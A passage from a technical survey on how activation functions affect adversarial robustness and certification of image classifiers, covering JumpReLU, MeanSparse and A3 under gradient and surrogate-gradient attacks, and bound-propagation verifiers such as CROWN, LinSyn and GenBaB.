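The table gives their white-box results for the wide residual network. PGD took seven steps, with ε = 0.01. The last two columns show the average perturbation that each attack needed to fool the network on nearly every image, as a percentage of the image's size. The trust-region attack is related to the Carlini-Wagner attack but takes less computation.

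| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | DeepFool ℓ∞, size needed | Trust region, size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 94.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary | JumpReLU | 92.6 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 93.7 | 60.4 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial | JumpReLU | 93.0 | 67.9 | 44.4 | 6.1 |

The trust-region attack's results suggest that JumpReLU improves robustness by 27 to 46%, and a better attack might find a smaller gain. DeepFool's results suggest a tenfold gain for the ordinary network, but DeepFool uses much larger perturbations than necessary. It fools the network with JumpReLU using perturbations of 14.3%, while the trust-region attack needs only 1.9%. DeepFool assumes that the network is nearly linear, and JumpReLU's jumps break that assumption.

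The gain of 7.5 points under PGD is also doubtful. JumpReLU has zero slope for inputs between 0 and κ, so the white-box attacks, which used the network's own gradient, got no gradient through neurons in that range. An attacker could use ReLU's slope on the backward pass instead, which would restore the gradient through those neurons.

Erichson and colleagues did something close to this when they computed attacks on the plain ReLU network and tried them on the JumpReLU version. These transferred examples reduced the ordinary wide residual network's accuracy to 0.4%, slightly lower than the white-box attack did, and the adversarially trained network's to 70.3%, slightly higher than the white-box attack did. A surrogate-gradient attack should be stronger than both the transfer and white-box attacks because it measures its progress on the real JumpReLU network at every step.

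Another of their experiments suggests gradient masking. They computed PGD examples on networks with different values of κ and tested each network's examples on the others. Examples made at a low κ also fooled networks with a higher κ, but not the other way round. A high κ therefore seems to degrade the gradient more than it protects the network. They also noted that one could compute gradients at a large κ and classify with a smaller one, though they called this setup "somewhat pathological".

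Erichson and colleagues also tried drawing κ at random on each run. The trust-region attack then needed perturbations of 18.1% instead of 6.1% on the adversarially trained network and still failed on many images. They acknowledged that this relies on obfuscated gradients. An attacker would average the gradient over the random draws, as with stochastic activation pruning.

### MeanSparse: flattening around the mean

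MeanSparse, from 2024, removes small variations around a channel's mean instead of small values. A channel is the set of neurons in a convolutional layer that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. Sajjad Amini, Mohammadreza Teymoorianfard and two colleagues argue that these variations matter little to the network's normal work but are very useful to an attacker. They apply MeanSparse to networks that have already had adversarial training.

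For a pre-activation v in a channel with mean μ, the operator is

m(v) = μ if |v − μ| ≤ T, and v otherwise

The result then goes into the network's usual activation. The threshold T comes from a small optimisation problem. Suppose we want to replace v by a number u that is close to v, but have to pay a fixed price λ whenever u differs from the mean:

minimise over u: ½(u − v)² + λ · [1 if u ≠ μ, otherwise 0]

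The best choice is either u = μ, which adds ½(v − μ)² to the objective, or u = v, which adds λ. The mean gives the smaller value when |v − μ| is below √(2λ), so T = √(2λ).

Some channels vary much more than others, so MeanSparse sets T = ασ_c, where σ_c is the channel's standard deviation. One pass over the training images, with the weights frozen, gives μ and σ_c for every channel. The only number left to choose is α, which the whole network shares. At α = 0 nothing changes, and the network loses more information as α grows, so the aim is to find a value large enough to raise robust accuracy but small enough not to lower clean accuracy.

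#### Four values

If a channel has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.40, and α = 0.25, then T = 0.10 and every pre-activation from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes 0.50. The table shows four pre-activations before and after an attacker raises each by 0.05.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pre-activation | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| After MeanSparse | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
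| Slope at this point | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked pre-activation | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| After MeanSparse | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Change in output | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

MeanSparse completely blocks the attack on the first value. It more than doubles the attack's effect on the second, but this doesn't show up in the gradient because the slope there is zero. MeanSparse doesn't affect the other two values.

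As with quantised activations, the jumps restore nearly all the sensitivity that the flat band removes. If a channel's values follow a bell curve and α = 0.25, about 20% of them fall in the flat band, but the average change in the output for a small shift in one direction falls by only 0.4%. A distribution with a sharper peak at the mean would give a larger reduction. Still, this is a reason to expect only a small benefit, unless the attacker can't find the neurons that are about to jump.

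#### The gains under AutoAttack

In August 2024 one of MeanSparse's inventors, posting on GitHub as mrteymoorian (2024), in *[New Model] &lt;Amini2024MeanSparse&gt;*, submitted five MeanSparse models to the public leaderboard RobustBench. The largest was a wide residual network that had led the CIFAR-10 table without MeanSparse. The submission lists AutoAttack as the evaluation method for all five.

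On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MeanSparse raised that network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. On ImageNet at 4/255, an early version gained almost nothing (59.56% to 59.64%), but the submitted version reached 62.12% with a large vision transformer.

A gain of 1.6 points sounds small, but if it were real, it would be a bargain for a change that needs no training.

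#### What a surrogate gradient did to them

The obvious objection is that m(v) is flat around the mean, so a neuron in the flat band passes no gradient back to the attacker. The attacker can get around this by replacing m(v) with v when computing gradients, since the two never differ by more than T. In the example, this gives all four values a slope of 1, including the second, whose gradient the attacker needs most.

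RobustBench lists the results of such a test beside the AutoAttack figures. The test used BPDA with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. All figures are accuracy in per cent under perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Clean, before | Clean, with MeanSparse | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Surrogate gradients, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.68 | 93.60 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
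| Peng and colleagues' WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.27 | 93.24 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 75.13 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases, the network scores lower with MeanSparse than without it. The difference is 0.6 points for the largest network, 2.1 for Peng and colleagues' network, and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. The smallest differences amount to a few dozen test images, so these results don't establish that MeanSparse always does harm, but none of them shows the reported improvement.

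The ImageNet result deserves the same suspicion. It comes from AutoAttack as well, and the operator works in the same way there.

#### Why AutoAttack missed it

Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, may not catch this kind of masking, because gradient-free attacks are usually weaker than good white-box ones. It can miss a few per cent of images on which an attack with better gradients would have fooled the network. More restarts can help. On RobustBench, a k-winners-take-all network had a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% after one restart of PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack.

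Much larger failures are possible. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an extra front end that resisted PGD and the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, including FAB, which its inventors had thought resilient to gradient masking. Square Attack worked on single networks but failed on random ensembles of them. The researchers estimate that these ensembles come close to the best AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but have practically no accuracy under adaptive attacks.

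MeanSparse is a milder case, since most neurons lie outside the flat band and still pass on their gradients, which is also how it fits the leaderboard's rules. According to the project's description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a defence must "in general" have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. The rules exist because defences that break them often only make gradient attacks harder. An activation with a flat band satisfies the wording of the first rule but still makes these attacks somewhat harder.

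RobustBench's ranking did work, however. It orders models by their robustness to the strongest known attack, so the MeanSparse version of WRN-94-16 now ranks second, behind the unmodified network.

### Activation Amplification and Attenuation: training the change in

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes A3, a module that rescales activations. Unlike JumpReLU and MeanSparse, which are applied to already trained networks, A3 is added before adversarial training and trained together with the rest of the network. It is still relevant here because Gonçalves and colleagues also switched the module off after training, which separates the effect of the altered activations from the effect of training with them.

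A3 usually sits after the last block of layers. It first averages each channel over all positions in the image. A small learned matrix turns these averages into a mask m, with a value close to 1 or 0 for each channel. Let s₁ be the total size of all the activations and s₂ the total size of those in the masked channels. Then

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

Scale = f for masked channels, and 1 − f for the others

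attenuated activation = z · (1 − Scale)

amplified activation = z · (1 + Scale)

Suppose four channels have total activations of 50, 30, 15 and 5, and the mask covers the last two. Then s₁ = 100, s₂ = 20 and f = 0.66. Attenuation multiplies the masked channels by 0.34 and the others by 0.66, which gives 33, 20, 5 and 2. The masked channels' share of the total drops from 20% to 11%. Amplification instead raises their share from 20% to 24%.

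The finished network uses only attenuation, but training also uses amplification as a negative example. One extra loss penalises the network if an attacked image with attenuation has a higher cross-entropy than a clean image with amplification. Another pushes the attenuated logits for attacked and clean images towards each other and away from the amplified logits.

Gonçalves and colleagues used a smooth mask instead of picking the top k, to avoid what happened to k-winners-take-all. They tested A3 with FGSM, PGD, a Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, all at 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

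| Attack | Without A3 | Trained with A3, then switched off | With A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 85.0 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| FGSM | 57.0 | 57.8 | 62.4 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.1 | 51.6 | 58.7 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.5 | 48.9 | 57.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 30 steps | 48.2 | 51.6 | 52.3 |
| AutoAttack | 44.3 | 46.7 | 47.3 |

A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. PGD's loss function may explain the gap, since running PGD for more steps doesn't close it. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, which depends on the size of the logits as well as their order, and A3 changes that size from image to image. The attack could therefore raise the loss without bringing the image any closer to another class. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares logits directly, the gain is 4.1 points.

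As the middle column shows, switching the module off lowers accuracy by 7.1 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack. About four fifths of the gain under AutoAttack therefore remains without rescaling at test time. This part comes from the weights the network learned alongside A3, and the altered activations themselves contribute very little.

Gonçalves and colleagues ran three checks for gradient masking. Accuracy fell as PGD took more steps, it fell as ε grew, and Square Attack did less damage than the white-box attacks in AutoAttack. These results make severe masking unlikely, but they can't rule out a milder kind, and the difference between the PGD and AutoAttack results suggests there is some. The formula for the mask also contains random noise. If that noise stays on after training, a proper attack would have to average over it.

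The smaller gain under AutoAttack is fairly consistent. On a wide residual network, A3 raised accuracy from 48.2% to 51.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.7% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100. With TRADES instead of standard adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 gains were 2.3 points for ResNet-18 and 2.1 for the wide network. On Tiny-ImageNet, A3 gained between 0.9 and 2.9 points, although another module, EMFF, did better in two of the six comparisons. A3 adds only about 2% to ResNet-18's weights and 0.4% to its computation.

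However, A3 is sensitive to where it is placed. Moving it one block earlier in ResNet-18 cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.3% to 44.8%, and using it in both places cut accuracy to 36.9%. The baseline is also weak, since the ReLU ResNet-18 in *RCR-AF* scored 2.5 points higher under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 than the ResNet-18 with A3. The two networks were trained with different recipes. A3 might also improve the stronger one, but a better recipe would have improved the baseline more than A3 did.

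## How is a network certified when its activation is not ReLU?

Verifiers certify a network with a curved activation much as they do a ReLU network, by enclosing each activation between two straight lines and carrying the lines through to the output. A ReLU neuron is often exactly linear over the inputs it can receive, but a curved activation never is, so the two lines always leave a gap. Tighter lines and more computing time can recover much of the lost precision, but only for networks far smaller than those that lead the robustness rankings.

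### From the pixels to the output margin

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. If the lowest possible margin over all allowed perturbations is positive for every other class, the network is safe on that image. Finding the exact minimum is usually too slow, so bound propagation computes a number that is guaranteed to be no higher:

1. For each neuron, find an interval [l, u] that contains every value the pre-activation can take.
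2. Find two straight lines that enclose the activation over that interval.
3. Start from the margin and work backwards, replacing each activation with one of its lines, until the bound on the margin is a linear function of the pixels.
4. Minimise that linear function over the allowed perturbations, which takes a single formula.

The two-pixel network from the first section shows the benefit of this. It computes z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 3x₂, and classifies correctly whenever F = σ(z₁) − 10σ(z₂) is positive. The network is safe at (0.5, 0.25) with ε = 0.08, but bounding each neuron separately gave a worst case of −0.19 for F, which is negative and so doesn't prove that the network is safe.

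With ε = 0.08, z₁ lies between 0.51 and 0.99, so the first neuron is always on and σ(z₁) = z₁ exactly. The second neuron is unstable, because z₂ lies between −0.57 and 0.07. The straight line between the two ends of the ReLU curve on that interval lies on or above the curve:

σ(z₂) ≤ 0.109(z₂ + 0.57)

F falls as σ(z₂) rises, so the upper line is the one to substitute:

F ≥ z₁ − 1.09(z₂ + 0.57) = 0.91x₁ + 2.28x₂ − 0.62

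The right-hand side has a minimum of about 0.145, reached when both pixels are as dark as allowed, at (0.42, 0.17). This is positive, so the network is safe. The lines work where the earlier attempt failed because they bound both neurons in terms of the same two pixels.

### The general theorem

Early methods of this kind relied on ReLU's two straight pieces. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, extended the idea to any activation that two lines can enclose. Their method, CROWN, needs the following for each neuron with pre-activation y in [l, u]:

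h_L(y) = α_L(y + β_L) and h_U(y) = α_U(y + β_U)

h_L(y) ≤ σ(y) ≤ h_U(y) for every y in [l, u]

The main theorem says that if every neuron has such a pair of lines, then each output f_j of the network has two explicit linear functions of the image that enclose it:

f_j^L(x) ≤ f_j(x) ≤ f_j^U(x) for every allowed x

The proof builds these functions backwards from the output. The upper function starts with a coefficient of 1 on output j. Going back through a linear layer multiplies the coefficients by that layer's weights. Going back through an activation multiplies each positive coefficient by the slope of the upper line, α_U, and each negative one by the slope of the lower line, α_L. The constant terms add up along the way. The lower function is built the same way, but with the two lines swapped.

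If the lower function ends up as a·x + b, its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball around the image x₀ is

a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + ...)

For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of a replaces the sum. CROWN computes the intervals [l, u] by applying the same procedure to each layer in turn, as if it were the last. A larger ε widens the intervals and changes the lines, so CROWN uses a binary search to find the largest ε it can certify.

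The computation required grows with m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Reluplex, an exact solver, can take several hours on a network of 300 neurons.

### Lines around ReLU and tanh

The table gives possible enclosing lines for three neurons, along with the area between the lines, a common measure of looseness.

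| Activation | Interval | Lower line | Upper line | Area between lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | [0, 2] | y | y | 0 |
| ReLU | [−1, 2] | y | (2/3)(y + 1) | 1.5 |
| Tanh | [0, 2] | 0.48y | 0.42y + 0.34 | 0.56 |

On [0, 2], ReLU is the line y, so a line can replace it exactly. On [−1, 2], it has a corner, so it is bounded by one line above and one below. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. For an input interval [l, u] that contains the corner, CROWN uses a lower slope of 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller gap below the curve. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope. CROWN's more flexible choice increased the certified perturbation size by up to 26%.

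Tanh bends downwards to the right of zero. Between y = 0 and y = 2, the chord joining the endpoints therefore lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it. The chord has a slope of tanh(2)/2 ≈ 0.48, and the tangent at y = 1 has a slope of 1 − tanh²(1) ≈ 0.42.

A stable ReLU neuron adds no relaxation error, while a tanh neuron adds some unless its interval is a single point. But the unstable ReLU neuron in this example adds more error than the tanh neuron. Whether ReLU or tanh is easier to certify depends on how many ReLU neurons are unstable, and training can reduce that number.

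The gap between an activation's upper and lower linear bounds also depends on the width w of the input interval. If a smooth activation bends in only one direction over the interval, the gap between its chord and its tangent at the midpoint is at most w²/8 times the largest magnitude of its second derivative on the interval. Halving w cuts this limit by at least three quarters. For a ReLU whose input interval is centred on zero, the upper line is w/4 above the corner, so halving w only halves the gap.

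### When a sigmoid's interval spans zero

A sigmoid bends upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. If the interval includes zero, the chord can cross the curve, and then it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. CROWN instead fixes the upper line at the left end of the curve and finds the point d ≥ 0 at which a line from there just touches the curve:

(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ'(d)

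This equation has no simple solution, so a binary search finds d. If d is greater than u, the chord is a valid upper line. The lower line starts from the right end and touches the curve to the left of zero.

On [−2, 2], the upper line bounding the sigmoid touches the curve at about x = 0.92. The upper and lower lines both have a slope of 0.20 and are 0.05 apart. On [−6, 6], the slope is 0.11 and the lines are 0.32 apart. The upper line reaches 1.32 at the right-hand end, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1. Intervals tend to widen in later layers because errors from earlier layers add up, and these wider intervals can make the bounds looser still.

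DeepPoly, another bound-propagation method, encloses sigmoid and tanh with different lines from CROWN's, and no choice of lines is always best. In a comparison on 100 MNIST images, CROWN verified 53 images for a six-layer sigmoid network and DeepPoly verified 30. For a tanh network of the same size, CROWN verified 18 and DeepPoly 38.

### Do CROWN's results favour ReLU?

Zhang and colleagues certified separate networks for each of four activations. The table gives the average perturbation size that CROWN could prove harmless. They left out the CIFAR-10 sigmoid network because it was much less accurate than the others.

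| Data | Distance | ReLU | Sigmoid | Arctan | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, in units of 1/255 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, in units of 1/255 | 0.29 | – | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.052 | – | 0.025 | 0.025 |

ReLU has the largest certified size in every row, but this doesn't show that ReLU is easier to certify. Zhang and colleagues took the ReLU networks from earlier work and trained the others, choosing the learning rate and weight decay to reach similar accuracy. A small certified size could mean that the bounding lines are loose or that the trained network really is fragile.

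The gap between sigmoid and tanh must come from training, because the two functions are the same curve at different scales:

tanh(z) = 2s(2z) − 1

Rescaling the weights and adjusting the biases turns a tanh network into a sigmoid network with exactly the same outputs. The lines that bound the activation rescale too, so CROWN can certify the same perturbations for both versions. Yet on MNIST, the trained sigmoid network's certified perturbation size was 80% larger than the tanh network's. If training alone can produce a difference that large, it could also explain ReLU's lead.

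### Deriving the lines automatically

Someone has to work out valid lines for each new activation, and until recently this was a job for experts. SiLU and GELU are awkward because they bend in different directions in different places. AutoLiRPA, a general bound-propagation library, can break such a function into simpler steps. For SiLU, z·s(z), it first encloses the sigmoid and then the product. On [−1.5, 5.5], this gives

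−0.15z − 0.495 ≤ SiLU(z) ≤ 0.825z + 0.96

The lower line is very loose. At z = 5.5, SiLU is 5.48 but the line is at −1.32. The second step has mostly lost the information that the two factors depend on the same z, so it has to allow for combinations that can't occur, such as z = 5.5 with a sigmoid of 0.18.

Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, treat the activation as a whole and need only its formula. To find an upper line, their program does the following:

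1. It samples the activation at evenly spaced points and uses linear programming to find the lowest line, measured by the area beneath it, that stays above all the samples.
2. It searches for the place between samples where the curve rises furthest above the line, and lifts the line by that amount plus a tiny safety margin.
3. It asks dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, to prove that the curve never crosses the line. If the proof fails, it lifts the line by another 0.000001 and tries again.

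For a sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] sampled at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75, the best line above the samples is 0.204z + 0.511. The curve rises 0.016 above this line at z ≈ 0.91, so the second step has to raise the line by that much. The program only accepts a line that dReal has proved valid, so mistakes in the first two steps cannot make it accept an invalid line.

The table compares LinSyn with AutoLiRPA's step-by-step lines on the same convolutional networks. It gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each method certified and the total running time in seconds. "Log-log" is a sigmoid-like function used in forecasting.

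| Data | Activation | AutoLiRPA, certified | LinSyn, certified | AutoLiRPA, time | LinSyn, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 8/255 | SiLU | 34 | 76 | 15 | 796 |
| MNIST, ε = 8/255 | GELU | 1 | 72 | 359 | 814 |
| MNIST, ε = 8/255 | Log-log | 0 | 24 | 38 | 867 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1/255 | SiLU | 3 | 35 | 69 | 1,077 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1/255 | GELU | 0 | 31 | 1,217 | 1,163 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1/255 | Log-log | 59 | 69 | 98 | 717 |

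Both methods analysed the same trained networks, so this comparison isolates the effect of the lines, which CROWN's comparison of activations could not do. The certified figure for the MNIST network with GELU rose from almost zero to 72%. A low certified figure for an unusual activation may therefore be due more to the verifier than to the activation.

LinSyn did not improve on AutoLiRPA for an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. LinSyn certified 91% of inputs and AutoLiRPA 93%. An LSTM multiplies the sigmoid of one number by the tanh of another. These two factors depend on separate inputs, so bounding each operation separately loses little precision.

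### Splitting ReLU neurons

When the linear bounds on the activations are too loose to prove an image safe, a verifier can split the problem into smaller cases, a method called branch-and-bound. This works especially well for ReLU because an unstable neuron is linear on each side of zero.

In the two-pixel network with ε = 0.085, z₂ lies between −0.59 and 0.09, and bound propagation gives F ≥ −0.01. This narrowly fails to prove the network safe. Splitting the second neuron at zero produces two easier problems:

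- If z₂ ≤ 0, the neuron is off and F = z₁, which is at least 0.495.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, the neuron is on and F = z₁ − 10z₂ = −8x₁ + 29x₂, which is at least 0.105.

Both are positive, so the network is safe. Neither case needs a relaxation, and 0.105 is the exact minimum.

Each split can double the number of cases, so a few dozen unstable neurons could produce billions. Verifiers are therefore designed to settle most cases early and choose splits carefully. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives an example in which the obvious choice, splitting the neuron with the wider range, is wrong. One neuron ranges over [−2, 18] and another over [−4, 4], and they affect the output equally. At the point where the proof fails, the first has a pre-activation of 8 and the second 0. The upper line is 1 above the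 true value for the first neuron and 2 above for the second, so splitting the second removes more of the error.

A verifier can also reuse what it has proved. Suppose it has shown that the network is safe whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both off. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) turns this result into the constraint z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, where each z is now 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The constraint is valid in every remaining case and can tighten the bounds in some of them.

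### Splitting curves

When a verifier splits the input interval of a curved activation, the function is still curved on each half, so both halves still need enclosing lines. These lines are tighter because the intervals are narrower. For tanh on [0, 2], splitting at 1 reduces the total area between the lines from 0.56 to 0.12.

Zero also has no special status for most curves, so the verifier has to choose where to split. GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, picks the point p that minimises the area left over:

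area between the lines on [l, p] + area between the lines on [p, u]

It works out the best splitting point p in advance for a grid of possible intervals and stores the results in a table, which takes a minute or two for a simple activation. For tanh on [0, 2], the best point is about 0.9, and splitting there reduces the area only slightly more than splitting in the middle.

GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would raise the bound on the margin. Recomputing the whole bound for each candidate would take too long, so GenBaB saves the linear bounds on every neuron from the first pass, expressed in terms of the pixels, and uses them as a shortcut from the split neuron back to the image.

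Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 networks they had trained adversarially. The tests used ε = 1/255 and allowed 300 seconds per image. They first removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those on which PGD could fool the network. The table shows how many of the 100 remaining images the verifier proved safe. The middle column gives the results without splitting, when the verifier still adjusts the slopes of the lines to suit each image.

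| Activation | Layers × neurons per layer | Without splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 4 × 500 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine | 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine | 4 × 500 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |

Splitting helps every network, and it helps sine most. Sine bends back and forth, so one pair of lines fits it badly over a wide interval. The gains shrink as the networks get wider, and even the widest here has only 500 neurons per layer. The rows can't be used to rank the activations, because each network has its own set of difficult images.

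Choosing which neuron to split mattered more than choosing where to split it. On the smallest sine network, a simple splitting method verified 9 images. The better estimate of which neuron to split raised this to 56, and optimising the splitting points raised it to 60. Optimising the points helped most with GELU, where it raised the count on the smallest network from 74 to 82. On the smallest tanh network, it added only one image.

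### Transformers and power grids

GenBaB can also split the inputs of operations that take two numbers, such as the products and divisions inside a transformer. It encloses these operations between planes instead of lines. Shi and colleagues tested this on small vision transformers and on a network for planning the output of power stations, a problem whose constraints involve sines, squares and products.

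These networks also contain ReLU neurons, so the table includes a version that splits only the ReLU neurons. The last column gives the number of cases in which PGD found no counterexample, which is the most any correct verifier could prove.

| Network | Without splitting | Splitting ReLU only | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
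| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power flow | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from splitting ReLU neurons. Splitting the other operations adds only one or two verified cases per network. The sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU networks have no ReLU neurons, so they provide much stronger evidence for splitting curved activations. On LSTMs trained on CIFAR-10, which also have no ReLU neurons, GenBaB raised the number of verified cases only from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14 out of 100.

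### The 2026 verification competition

Teams compare verifiers each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), summarises the 2025 competition, which eight teams entered. Eleven teams entered in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN, adjustable slopes and GenBaB, came first. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, and the French tool PyRAT came third.

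The ranking adds up scores from many tasks, most of them on ReLU networks, so it only indirectly measures how well a tool handles curved activations. Bright supports only ReLU and still came seventh. The tasks with other nonlinearities include two small vision transformers, the power-flow networks, and binarised networks that recognise traffic signs. The transformers have about 70,000 weights each and classify only 60% and 62% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Tools have to prove them safe at ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit.

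A verifier can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues point out that earlier work with the verifier Marabou reported proofs for 96 of 100 images on a sigmoid network, although PGD could fool the network on 8 of the 100. At least four of those proofs must have been false. The competition discourages such errors by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a right one. It also includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss.

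### Learned activations

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection has its own learned curve, so no one can prepare the lines before training. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method for computing bounds on the network's output.

It replaces each learned curve with a chain of straight segments and keeps track of the largest error this causes. More segments mean a smaller error but a harder problem for the solver, so the method has a fixed total to share out. It first finds the best breakpoints for each curve and each possible number of segments. It then chooses the numbers that minimise

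Σ over curves of (sensitivity of the output to that curve) × (error of its segments)

Suppose two curves have sensitivities of 9 and 1, and the error for each curve with k segments is 1/k². Splitting eight segments equally gives a total sensitivity-weighted error of 9/16 + 1/16 = 0.63. Giving five to the first curve and three to the second reduces the total to 9/25 + 1/9 = 0.47.

A curved activation can be approximated by a chain of straight segments, and any such chain is a weighted sum of ReLUs. The network then becomes a ReLU network with a small bounded error at each approximated activation, which existing solvers can handle with little change. SPLASH activations are already chains of straight segments, so they would need no approximation.

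Schwartz and colleagues compared their method, which averaged five segments per curve, with one that gave every curve five. With inputs that varied by up to 0.01, their method gave narrower output ranges on 10 of 13 networks, the same range on one, and wider ranges on two. On a weather network with about 22,000 weights, it reduced the width of the range from 0.715 to 0.511. On a network with 53,000 weights, the computation exceeded the 1,000-second time limit in nearly every setting.

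The ranges are still very loose. When the weather network's inputs could vary ten times as much, the width of the output range rose only from 0.511 to 0.691. It should have grown far more if most of it reflected real changes in the output, so most of it is probably approximation error. Schwartz and colleagues also measured each curve at only 1,000 points and left out the correction for its behaviour between them, which they judged negligible, so the published ranges are not strictly proven. The tests didn't include image classifiers, so they don't show whether any of the KANs that researchers have attacked are certifiably robust.

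### Certifying without looking at the activation

Two other approaches do not use enclosing lines. One is to build the network with a small Lipschitz constant. The other is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier, including one with discontinuous or rounded activations, because it uses only the classifier's predictions.

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability at least p, where p is more than ½, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

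τ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here τ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With τ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified length is 0.32. The guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies, not the original network's answer to a single image, and the network has to stay accurate despite the noise.

Nobody can know p exactly, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and certifying a large length takes many runs. If τ = 0.25 and every noisy copy gets the same answer, 1,000 runs certify a length of 0.62 with 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 runs certify 0.95 with the same confidence.

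## Which activations make certified training easier?

Activations with flat regions make certified training easier, because a neuron whose input stays in a flat region passes on no uncertainty. ReLU is flat on one side, and in 2021 a version that is flat on both sides raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7 percentage points. Better training recipes soon brought plain ReLU to about the same level. Researchers have hardly tested smooth activations.

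Certified training computes provable bounds while the network is learning, so the weights can adapt to make the bounds tight. The bounds have to be computed for every training image, which favours bounds that need very little computation.

### Carrying intervals through the network

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit. Lechner and colleagues used it for 8-bit networks. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that it also works well for ordinary ones. If the inputs to a linear layer have intervals with centres μ and half-widths r, the outputs have

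centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A continuous activation that never decreases then turns [l, u] into [σ(l), σ(u)]. Unlike linear relaxation, this step is exact even for a curve.

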